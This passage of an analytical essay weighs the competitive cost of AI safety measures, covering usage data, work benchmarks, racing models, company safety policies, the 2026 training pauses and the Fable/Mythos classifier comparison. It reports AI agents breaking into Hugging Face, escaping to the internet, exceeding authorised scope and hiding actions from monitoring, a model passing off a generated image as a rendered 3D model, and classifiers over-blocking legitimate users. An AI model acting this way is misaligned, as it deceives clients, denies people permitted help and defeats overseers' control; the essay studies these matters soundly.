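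Customers' habits may matter too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports, using February 2026 data, that people get better results the longer they have used Claude. This skill won't keep anyone from switching if it carries over to other AI systems, but if it is specific to one product, it helps whichever company the customer started with.

When customers use several vendors, a safe design loses less business by refusing some tasks, but this doesn't necessarily reduce the danger. If the design refuses the riskiest 10% of tasks, its customers will take those tasks to a less careful company. A developer who only wants a share of the market can accept that, but one who wants to reduce total risk can't, unless most of the risk was in the other 90%.

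### Where people use AI for work

The 90% and 10% weights used so far are invented. In practice, people use AI for some kinds of work far more than others. According to Anthropic's June 2026 index, computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude's usage but only 4% of US jobs. Management accounts for 4% of sessions and 7% of jobs.

Suppose a safe design is half as good as its rival at programming and equal at everything else. With an elasticity of 1, it produces 97% of its rival's output if we weight programming at 4%, based on the number of workers, and 81% if we weight it at 30%, based on what customers currently use AI for. Whether the design looks competitive can therefore depend on which weighting we choose.

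Claude's users are not a random sample, since Anthropic sells a popular tool for programmers. The share also measures usage, not money, and much of that usage isn't paid work. In spring 2026, around 35% of weekday chat and Cowork conversations were personal, as were just under half of weekend ones. Among work conversations, 20% produced documents and reports, 9% explanations, 7% email drafts and 6% analyses and summaries. Most of these shouldn't be especially difficult for a safe design, so programming seems the bigger worry.

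Better-paid work also tends to use more computing. Marketing managers earn about $80 an hour and editors about $37, and conversations about marketing managers' tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as those about editors' tasks. A developer that charges by the token and loses the most difficult work would therefore lose a larger share of its revenue than of its conversations. The pattern has big exceptions, though. Pharmacists earn almost three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks use only about a twentieth as many tokens.

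Claude's Opus models, which were among the most capable available, served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. This suggests that programmers care more than other users about having a very strong model, though default settings and subscription limits probably explain part of the difference. A safe design that is slightly weaker than the best rival might therefore lose many programmers but few of the people who want help with an email.

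### How good is AI at paid work?

Two tests compare AI's work with that of professionals. GDPval, from OpenAI, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quote for a medical equipment company. Professionals need about seven hours per task on average (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). Experts compare the AI's result with a person's and choose the better one, or call it a tie.

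Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index, which uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, including product animations, floor plans and sound effects. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects took an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $633, with a median of $200. An AI succeeds on a project only if human judges think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

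| Date | Test | Best result | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GDPval (wins and ties) | 47.6% | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| February 2026 | GDPval (wins and ties) | 74% | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| October 2025 | Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | Manus |
| February 2026 | Remote Labor Index | 4% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| July 2026 | Remote Labor Index | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5 |
| 10 November 2026 | Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 |

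The first GDPval result comes from Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), and both February figures come from Brand and Burnham. The July result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November figure comes from *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

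In the November ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed Fable 5.2, with 21.3% and 20.8%. A safe design that matched Claude Opus 5.5 would complete only about half as many projects as Fable 5.2. One four months behind, and so only as good as July's leader, would complete fewer than 40% as many.

Some of the increase came from better testing conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the original tests gave systems an hour per project and little relevant software. By July 2026, systems had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticised drafts before the final version. The spending limit had risen from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for the more expensive Fable 5.

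If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950, given its 15.8% success rate. Claude Opus 4.8, with a $50 budget and an 8.3% success rate, would have cost about $600 per accepted project. These are upper limits, because the researchers chose budgets that most projects wouldn't exhaust, but they show that the system that completes more projects isn't always cheaper per success. A safe design with a lower success rate could still be competitive for customers who can cheaply recognise and discard its failures.

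A newer model can also be worse at some kinds of paid work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found in September that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on its own version of GDPval. The points work like chess ratings, so Sol should win about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra also took fewer turns per task, 24 against Sol's 45. But Astra did better on a test of business workflows, scoring 69% to Sol's 60%.

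These results don't mean that AI could do 41% of people's jobs. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work, direct contact with clients, and work whose results take a long time to evaluate. Brand and Burnham point out that both tests put all the necessary information in the task, whereas real workers have to ask questions and deal with irrelevant files. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

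Among Hubinger's designs, imitative amplification could get a perfect score on both tests despite its best-known weakness, fine motor control, because neither test involves it. Narrow reward modelling would have trouble with the variety of work, since 240 projects from 23 fields might need dozens of separate systems.

In many niches, the main competitor is still a person. Even the best system failed on 58.7% of the projects in November 2026, so a safe design that also failed on them would lose that work to freelancers, not to unsafe AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, research done with the freelance platform Upwork and released on 10 November, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies profit when people use AI alongside freelancers, but their finding fits the idea that people still do much of the work.

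### Buyers who pay for reliability

Some safety measures make a system more useful to customers, especially when mistakes are expensive. Suppose an unconstrained system does 95% of tasks correctly and makes an unnoticed mistake in the other 5%. A safer one does 88% correctly, stops and asks for help on 10%, as narrow reward modelling does in unfamiliar situations, and makes an unnoticed mistake in 2%. A correct result is worth $100. When the safer system stops, a person does the task for $60, which leaves $40. If an unnoticed mistake costs *L* dollars, the average values per task are

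unconstrained: 95 − 0.05*L*
safer: 88 + 4 − 0.02*L* = 92 − 0.02*L*

The safer system is better whenever a mistake costs more than $100. If a mistake costs $20, as it might for a dull advertising slogan, the unconstrained system is slightly better ($94 against $91.60). If a mistake costs $1,000, as it might for a payroll error, the safer system is much better ($72 against $45). A benchmark that counts only correct answers would rank the unconstrained system first in both cases.

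Unnoticed mistakes are a problem for today's buyers. In one of the Center for AI Safety's examples, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a bathroom and a picture made from it. The 3D model was crude and had no textures, but the picture looked good because GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator. A client who looked only at the picture wouldn't have noticed. An AI judge that the researchers built to replace the human judges also accepted too much: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%.

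Customers often pay someone to repair AI's work. In a September 2026 survey, PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index* found that 36.6% of digital freelancers had been asked to fix or finish work made by AI, and 28.7% had been asked to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply. The survey doesn't show how often AI's work needs repair, but the seller of a system that leaves less to fix should be able to charge more.

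Reliability doesn't make every safe design competitive. Stopping in unfamiliar situations, admitting uncertainty and staying within the task all help a customer who worries about mistakes. Leaving virology out of the training data neither helps nor hurts an accountant, but it may make the system much less useful to a pharmaceutical company. Reliability also isn't the same as safety, since buyers would pay more for a reliable system with the wrong goals until they discovered those goals.

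## Should the comparison be with the strongest rival of the day?

Besides deciding which tasks count, someone judging a safe design has to choose which system to compare it with. The obvious choice is the contemporaneous rival, the strongest system that another developer has at the same time. Customers choose among products now on sale, and investors choose among existing companies. A government concerned about another country's AI worries about the systems that country has or will soon have. The model that a careful company would have built if it had been less careful doesn't exist, so no one can buy it, invest in it or be attacked with it.

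Customers seem to react quickly when a rival pulls ahead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reviews the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, which thezvi considers poor by the company's standards. One reason thezvi gives is that many users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This evidence is informal, and thezvi also mentions complaints about data retention and a possible summer lull. Still, Anthropic grew quickly even while struggling against its rivals, so a bad quarter evidently isn't a disaster while the whole market expands this fast.

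Anthropic made the same comparison in a filing for investors, warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

### How long anyone stays in front

OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch AI's finding that after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times by June 2026. The median model in that period led for about seven weeks, and the longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

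Epoch counted models, so a company that replaced its own best model added to the total. Globaia, which visualises Epoch's data, counts only 12 times the record passed from one lab to another after GPT-4 set it in March 2023. GPT-4 held first place until February 2024, so all 12 changes must have come since then. If the count runs to about November 2026, a lab kept the record for a little under three months at a time on average.

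A lead is the time a rival needs to reach the leader's present level, and neither figure measures exactly that. A model that loses first place to a rival after seven weeks was at most seven weeks ahead of that rival. But if its own maker's next model overtakes it, the lead over other makers may have been longer.

### Turning safety costs into weeks

Hubinger's training test is whether a group with a reasonable lead could afford a safe training method. Measuring against the current rival makes "afford" concrete, because a developer 13 weeks ahead can spend up to 13 weeks on safety before anyone catches up. Some safety measures weaken the model or use computing power instead of directly taking time, so we have to convert those effects into weeks.

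For a weaker model, this takes one division. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. A later estimate of its own puts the recent rate at 14. At 15 points a year, a design that costs 2 index points gives up

2 ÷ 15 × 52 ≈ 7 weeks.

If the best score rises 14 points a year, the safe model is about seven and a half weeks behind the best model. That is about as long as the median leader stays in front, which is seven weeks.

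Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring OpenAI introduced after its agents broke into Hugging Face adds about 20% in computing overhead. Globaia puts the growth of AI computing power at fivefold a year. If the developer's own supply grows that fast, it makes up for a 20% overhead in ln 1.2 ÷ ln 5 = 0.113 years, or about six weeks.

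| Safety cost | Weeks of lead it uses |
|---|---|
| Starting to train the next model six weeks late | 6 |
| Scoring 2 points lower on the index | 7 |
| Needing 20% more computing power for the same work | 6 |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research | Up to 2 per model |

A developer 13 weeks ahead could absorb the time lost in any two of the first three rows and would then be about level with its rival. The delays may overlap, since a team can repair its security during a delay it has already accepted. The computing estimate is probably too high because the monitoring may not apply to all of a company's work. The delay in the last row recurs with every model, so six or seven models would use up the 13 weeks unless the rival waits too or the developer gains time elsewhere.

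The conversion from points to time is rough. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months. That is 2 points a month, so by this measure a 2-point loss puts a developer about four weeks behind instead of seven. The discrepancy isn't surprising when the best score rises in jumps, but a developer shouldn't rely on these estimates to be accurate to the week.

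The exchange rate between lost points and delay also depends on how fast the industry is improving. The Straits Times reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If progress across the industry doubled to 30 points a year, a 2-point loss would equal three and a half weeks of progress, and a six-week delay would put a design 3.5 points behind instead of 1.7. Faster progress therefore favours safe designs that are slightly weaker but arrive on time over designs that are just as good but late.

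An index score can hide a gap on a few tasks, such as the large one that refusals caused for Claude Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions. The conversion therefore works best for a design that is a little worse at everything.

How much of the budget a measure uses also depends on the rival. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks uses up nearly half the lead. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Six weeks is about a fifth of that average. So the same delay is large for a company that competes with OpenAI for customers, but moderate for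 a government that compares the United States with China.

### What companies promise about their rivals

Some companies' safety policies address what rivals do. Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, committed the company to safeguards whether or not its rivals adopted them, though Anthropic reserved the right to revise key commitments if they didn't. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy specified the safeguards required at each capability level and committed Anthropic to pause if it didn't have them in place.

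Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, which the company has kept since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, gives the reason for the change. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The appendix covers three situations:

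| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed |
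| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" sets a high bar. It means roughly a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or one associated with a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

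Under the first commitment, Anthropic will use its lead for safety for as long as the lead lasts, though the appendix doesn't say how many weeks are significant. The table omits the most likely situation, in which another lab is level with Anthropic and careless. Neither promise to delay applies then, because the first requires a lead and the second requires evidence that every competitor is careful.

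Anthropic doesn't rule out pausing in that case. It writes that it would strongly consider a pause even where the appendix doesn't require one, which Anthropic (2026) lists among its April clarifications. It also sets some safeguards for itself that apply whatever others do. The delay announced in November suggests that the freedom to pause has some value, since apparently none of the three commitments required that delay. But competitors and the public can't count on a pause that Anthropic hasn't committed to.

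OpenAI's clause works in the opposite direction. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for severe risks, to say that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, then acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

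Anthropic promises to do more when its rivals are far behind or careful, and OpenAI reserves the right to do less when a rival is careless. Suppose a third lab releases a model that is very good at breaking into computers and puts no safeguards on it. If OpenAI's condition that its own safeguards stay more protective means more protective than that lab's, almost any safeguard would meet it. The condition about overall risk matters more, but it also gets easier to satisfy once a dangerous system is on sale, since the next one adds less danger. OpenAI's clause could therefore let standards fall step by step, with each company still slightly better than the worst.

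Both sets of rules may change soon. Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, although OpenAI still called it the foundation of its approach in a separate document that year on how it meets Californian and European law. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks policies on releasing dangerous models may also need to address the pace of development.

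### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work for safety reasons in 2026, which gives some evidence of what spending a lead costs.

OpenAI's first pause came after the Hugging Face attack, when it stopped some of its reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks, according to Axios's August article *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It stopped more kinds of work in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October. In the meantime, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope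 in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

In August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. The delay to pretraining, the first stage of building a model, came in November. By then Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Scripps News reported, and put off full use of one inside the company.

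These weeks brought some safety improvements. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found a weakness that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes.

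The effect on each company's position is harder to see. OpenAI says its September pause really hurt its competitive position. At 15 index points a year, 11 days of progress is about half a point, less than the difference between most neighbouring models. The shelved release left customers without GPT-6.1, but Epoch AI's staff were trying out GPT-6.2 Astra before the end of the year. Despite the summer's pauses, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Remote Labor Index in November.

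Anthropic's share price is weaker evidence than it looks. The stock was up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay. But Tech Trenches, a blog that is very sceptical of Anthropic, points out that a major stock index was adding the company the same day, which forces index funds to buy. Anthropic had also disclosed in its October filing that it had put off pretraining by more than a month, so investors already knew about that.

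The best evidence that caution can weaken a developer's competitive position comes from Mythos, a model Anthropic held back from February to June. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He has a reason to emphasise how much Anthropic sacrificed, but he is also better placed than outsiders to know.

This doesn't show that pauses do little competitive harm. Both companies slowed down in the same few months, and their relative position depends on the difference between their delays. If Anthropic loses six weeks and OpenAI loses four, Anthropic falls back by only two. The most damaging delay also hasn't had time to take effect, because the model whose pretraining Anthropic moved to January won't reach anyone until 2027.

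### When every developer watches the others

Rivals respond to each other, so comparing a design with the current rival wrongly treats that rival as fixed. If each developer adopts only as much safety as its lead permits, every improvement by one reduces how much safety the others think they can adopt without falling behind.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (perfect precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where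 *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The most safety the leader can afford is

*s* = Δ / *e*,

up to a maximum of 1. Take a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, so that the leader chooses *s* = 0.4. To win, the follower would have to take precautions below 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, which would make its victory worth less than 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it has no reason to cut corners. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower could win with precautions just under 0.4, and that is better than the 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 it gets by losing. It would overtake. The leader therefore stays at 0.4, and the chance of a disaster is 60%.

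A team that is ahead can give up some capability for safety, and how much depends on its lead and on the enmity between the teams. If two teams hate each other, the leader can give up only as much capability as it leads by. Halving the enmity doubles the safety that the same lead allows, which technical work on the safe design could not do by itself.

Information has a stranger effect. Working the model out for two teams with total enmity gives these chances of disaster:

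| Largest possible capability (*μ*) | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Teams that know nothing about the standings choose a moderate level of safety. A team that knows it is barely ahead has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, although with milder enmity and a small *μ* the order of the last two columns can reverse. The danger falls as *μ* rises, because skill then decides the race more than recklessness does. Adding teams increases the danger, since the top two are likely to be closer together. When all capabilities are known, enmity is total and *μ* = 1, the risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

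If this is right, constantly comparing oneself with the strongest rival is part of the problem, and a public ranking that changes every seven weeks is close to the worst case. But the model makes the race harsher than most real competition. It has one winner, one round, and no way to make or enforce an agreement. Its precautions bring no benefit except avoiding the disaster, whereas many real customers pay for reliability. The model fits a rapid takeoff much better than a market in which several companies sell AI for decades. It also concerns only knowledge of rivals' abilities. Knowing that a rival is keeping a promise to be careful could reduce the danger, since an agreement would need that knowledge.

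Rivals also copy good practices. Amodei says he asks new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few do, other companies become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators. This probably works best for measures that are cheap or attract staff, which are roughly the measures Anthropic's third commitment covers. In neither example did a company copy a rival's six-week delay.

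A comment by RogerDearnaley on StanislavKrym's post gives the usual argument for continuing to race. Suppose things go right with probability 80% if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly and 60% if anyone else does. Stopping alone then looks worse than racing. The argument leaves out how rivals would respond. If *q* is the chance that Anthropic gets there first when it races, racing gives 60% + 20% × *q*. If Anthropic drops out and the others hurry less, their 60% rises by *r*. Dropping out is better when *r* is larger than 20% × *q*, so if *q* is one half, the others would have to become more than 10 points safer. In the race model under the assumptions above, going from five teams to four lowers the risk by only 3 points, and going from three to two lowers it by 8.

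So the commenter's conclusion holds on these numbers, but it depends heavily on the 20-point difference. Every lab can believe it is the careful one, and if they all do, none stops, even though most would have to be wrong about their own advantage.

### Rivals' systems that nobody outside can see

A developer usually knows only what its rivals have released. While Anthropic was holding Mythos back, anyone comparing released models would have placed the company too low. At 15 points a year, four months of progress is about 5 points, more than twice the loss equivalent to the median time at the top. The gap between what companies have and what they sell may now be growing, since companies keep the models whose general release they pause.

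A rival's unreleased model matters little for paid work, since customers can't buy it, but it matters a lot for a decisive act or a race in AI research. If a developer thinks it is 13 weeks ahead, but its rival has an unreleased model that the developer's own public rankings would have taken 16 weeks to reveal, the developer is behind before it spends anything on safety. Anthropic admits in its appendix that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies and will have to use its judgment.

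Rivals' caution is also hard to verify. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replied that using the pause as cover would be so egregious that an employee would speak up. Until someone independent can check, a competitor that matches Anthropic's delay has to rely on Anthropic's own account of it.

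### Rivals that are holding back as well

The strongest rival is often another company with its own monitors, refusals and delays. Suppose two companies could each build a system that scores 100, and similar safeguards bring both down to 80. The two are equally competitive, which is a good result if the question is whether either will lose customers to the other by being careful. But comparing only these two misses the 20 points that each lost to its safeguards, and a third company that scores 85 without any safeguards would beat them both.

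The strongest rival may also be the wrong one to worry about. Suppose a developer has two competitors, a careful one that is 3 points ahead and a reckless one that is 1 point behind. Customers will compare the developer's product with the careful company's. But the reckless company matters more in deciding whether a delay would make the world safer, because a seven-week delay would let that company move 1 point ahead. The same delay would widen the stronger company's lead from 3 points to 5, which would cost the developer sales but leave the most capable system with a careful company.

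## Should the comparison be with the same company's own unconstrained model?

Measuring how many points a company lost because of its safeguards requires comparing its system with a version built without them but with the same data, computing power and staff.

Comparing a safe system with the same company's unconstrained one requires keeping the company's resources the same, including its computing power and its researchers' time. Suppose a developer spends 10% of its computing power on safety training and has some of its researchers build monitoring. Without the safety work, it would have used both the computing power and the researchers for something else, so removing the safety training from the finished model doesn't give the right comparison. Nobody can observe the system the developer would have built instead, so every measurement of this kind uses a substitute, and the choice of substitute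 affects the answer.

### Christiano's unaligned benchmark

In 2018, Paul Christiano described one substitute, the *unaligned benchmark*. This is a particular algorithm that could produce powerful but unsafe AI. He works out how it could cause trouble, then looks for a variant that is nearly as good but doesn't do anything terrible.

In his example, developers train three systems in parallel:

- A *policy* chooses actions and a *value function* estimates how well things are going. Both learn roughly as AlphaZero, a game-playing program, did. A search looks through many possible sequences of moves, and the policy then learns to predict the best move that the search found.
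- A *generative model* learns to predict what the AI will observe after each action.
- A *reward function* learns to predict the scores that people give to sequences of actions and predicted observations.

Christiano finds it plausible that this system, with very powerful networks, could decisively outcompete humans. He also thinks it is unsafe, because it searches for results that look good to people, and controlling what the sensors show may be much easier than making the world good. Inner alignment could also fail, leaving the policy with the wrong goals.

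Specifying the algorithm makes "nearly as good" testable in principle. The safe variant can use the same networks and search, so any shortfall comes from the changes that make it safe.

Christiano cares about the shortfall because a larger one puts more competitive pressure on everyone to give up on aligned AI and take their chances. The pressure applies to everyone because anyone with enough resources could run the benchmark algorithm. Comparing a company's safe model with its own unconstrained model shows only how much that company would gain by giving up on safety. Other companies may face a larger or smaller temptation.

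### Early measurements of the tax

Researchers began measuring the alignment tax on real language models around 2021. That year, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple methods, such as a prompt containing examples of a helpful and honest assistant, didn't reduce the performance of large models.

In 2022 OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on human preferences to make InstructGPT. The training lowered scores on some public tests, though mixing in some of the original kind of training recovered much of the loss. But people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

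The alignment tax also seemed to depend on model size. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper in which training models to be helpful and harmless reduced the capabilities of those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters and improved the capabilities of larger ones. This is encouraging for anyone worried about advanced AI, but the experiments tested making a chatbot polite and helpful, which is a different task from making a system safe when it can break into computers.

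### One model in two forms

The closest thing to a controlled comparison at the frontier is between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with the same underlying model and at the same price. Fable is available to everyone and has extra classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. Mythos is available to vetted organisations without some of these safeguards.

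In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos, so almost all of the performance loss is in the remaining sessions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5, a report on the model's tests, describes Fable's scores as broadly comparable to those of Mythos where the classifiers don't trigger and similar to those of Opus 4.8 where they do.

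Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, published in September, measures the difference on Terminal-Bench 4.0. In this test, an AI types commands to carry out 66 difficult tasks in areas such as computational biology and physics simulation.

| Kind of work | Cost of Fable's safeguards |
|---|---|
| Sessions without a fallback | About none |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, version 5 | 3 points (42% against 45%) |
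| Terminal-Bench 4.0, version 5.1 | 5 points (55.8% against 60.9%) |
| Most biology and chemistry requests, at the June launch | The whole advantage over Opus 4.8 |
| Hacking | The whole advantage over Opus 4.8 |

The Terminal-Bench differences are uncertain because each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. The 5-point difference is only about twice its own standard error, and the 3-point difference could easily be due to chance. On the public leaderboard, which used fewer trials, Fable 5 scored 44.5%, almost the same as the score Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.

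The loss is large on hacking. Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off produced a working attack on part of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts. Opus 5, which is newer than the model that handles hacking requests in Fable's place, did so in 131. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does.

But most people wouldn't count this as a loss, since preventing it is the purpose of the safeguard. The loss that matters is the help denied to people who weren't going to hurt anyone. For example, in blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. At launch, most biologists using Fable didn't get that advantage, although almost none of them were planning to make a weapon.

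Anthropic has since made Fable's safeguards less restrictive. From version 5.1 on, Fable can look for security flaws in source code, which is mostly useful to defenders, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to examine. Version 5.2 followed on November 9, and Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) again describes two products that differ only in their safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than 5.1 in early testing, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If nearly all of 5.1's blocks were in these two areas, about three quarters of them must have been for cybersecurity.

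Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If that is true, and people made similar requests under both, more than half of the blocks in version 5.1 hindered users without making anybody safer. In that case, part of the tax came from a fault in the classifiers and wasn't needed for safety.

The share of blocked sessions probably understates how much the blocking reduces Fable's usefulness. A security researcher who keeps getting answers from an older model may stop asking Fable about security. Their later sessions would then have no fallbacks and look the same in the data as a satisfied user's.

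The comparison also leaves out every disadvantage that safety measures impose on both products. Both went through the same alignment training. Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days with both, which some customers dislike. Anthropic delayed both by holding back its first Mythos model for months. The Fable and Mythos comparison is good evidence of how much the classifiers hurt Anthropic's competitiveness, but almost no evidence of how much its caution as a whole hurts it.

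### What classifiers cost to run

Classifiers also use computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested an early version, which Anthropic trained from written rules about what the model may and may not discuss. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic had already reduced this overhead by building the classifiers from a smaller model.

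*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four designs. The one meant for real products has two stages. First, a *linear probe*, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, screens everything. Then the probe and a separate classifier together examine whatever the probe flagged. This design was the hardest of the four to break and needed the least compute, and its refusal rate was acceptable.

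It is easy to see why two stages save money. The probe is nearly free because the model has already computed the activity it reads. Suppose it passes 5% of the traffic to a second stage that adds 24% to the cost of each answer it examines. The average overhead is then 0.05 × 24%, or about 1.2%. If the probe passes on a quarter of the traffic, the overhead is 6%. (These shares are made up, but the calculation shows that the overhead depends mostly on how selective the probe is.)

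Fable 5.1 uses the same structure for hacking. Its probe sends cybersecurity traffic to the second stage, so nearly all of a security company's requests would go there, but almost none of a novelist's would.

Comparing the overhead of different safeguards is useful only if we also know how well they work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports how many serious weaknesses testers found per thousand queries, so readers can compare protection as well as overhead. For Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours that found no universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on many tasks. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. A classifier that nobody could get past might add much more overhead.

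The total burden of classifiers also depends on how much they cover. The early classifiers for Anthropic's products blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Fable's classifiers cover hacking and, at launch, covered most of biology and chemistry. Classifiers have become more efficient, but they also block more subjects, which can easily matter more to users.

### Reasoning models before and after safety training

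Researchers outside the big companies can run cleaner experiments on open-weight models, because they can test the same model before and after safety training. In 2025, several did this with *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

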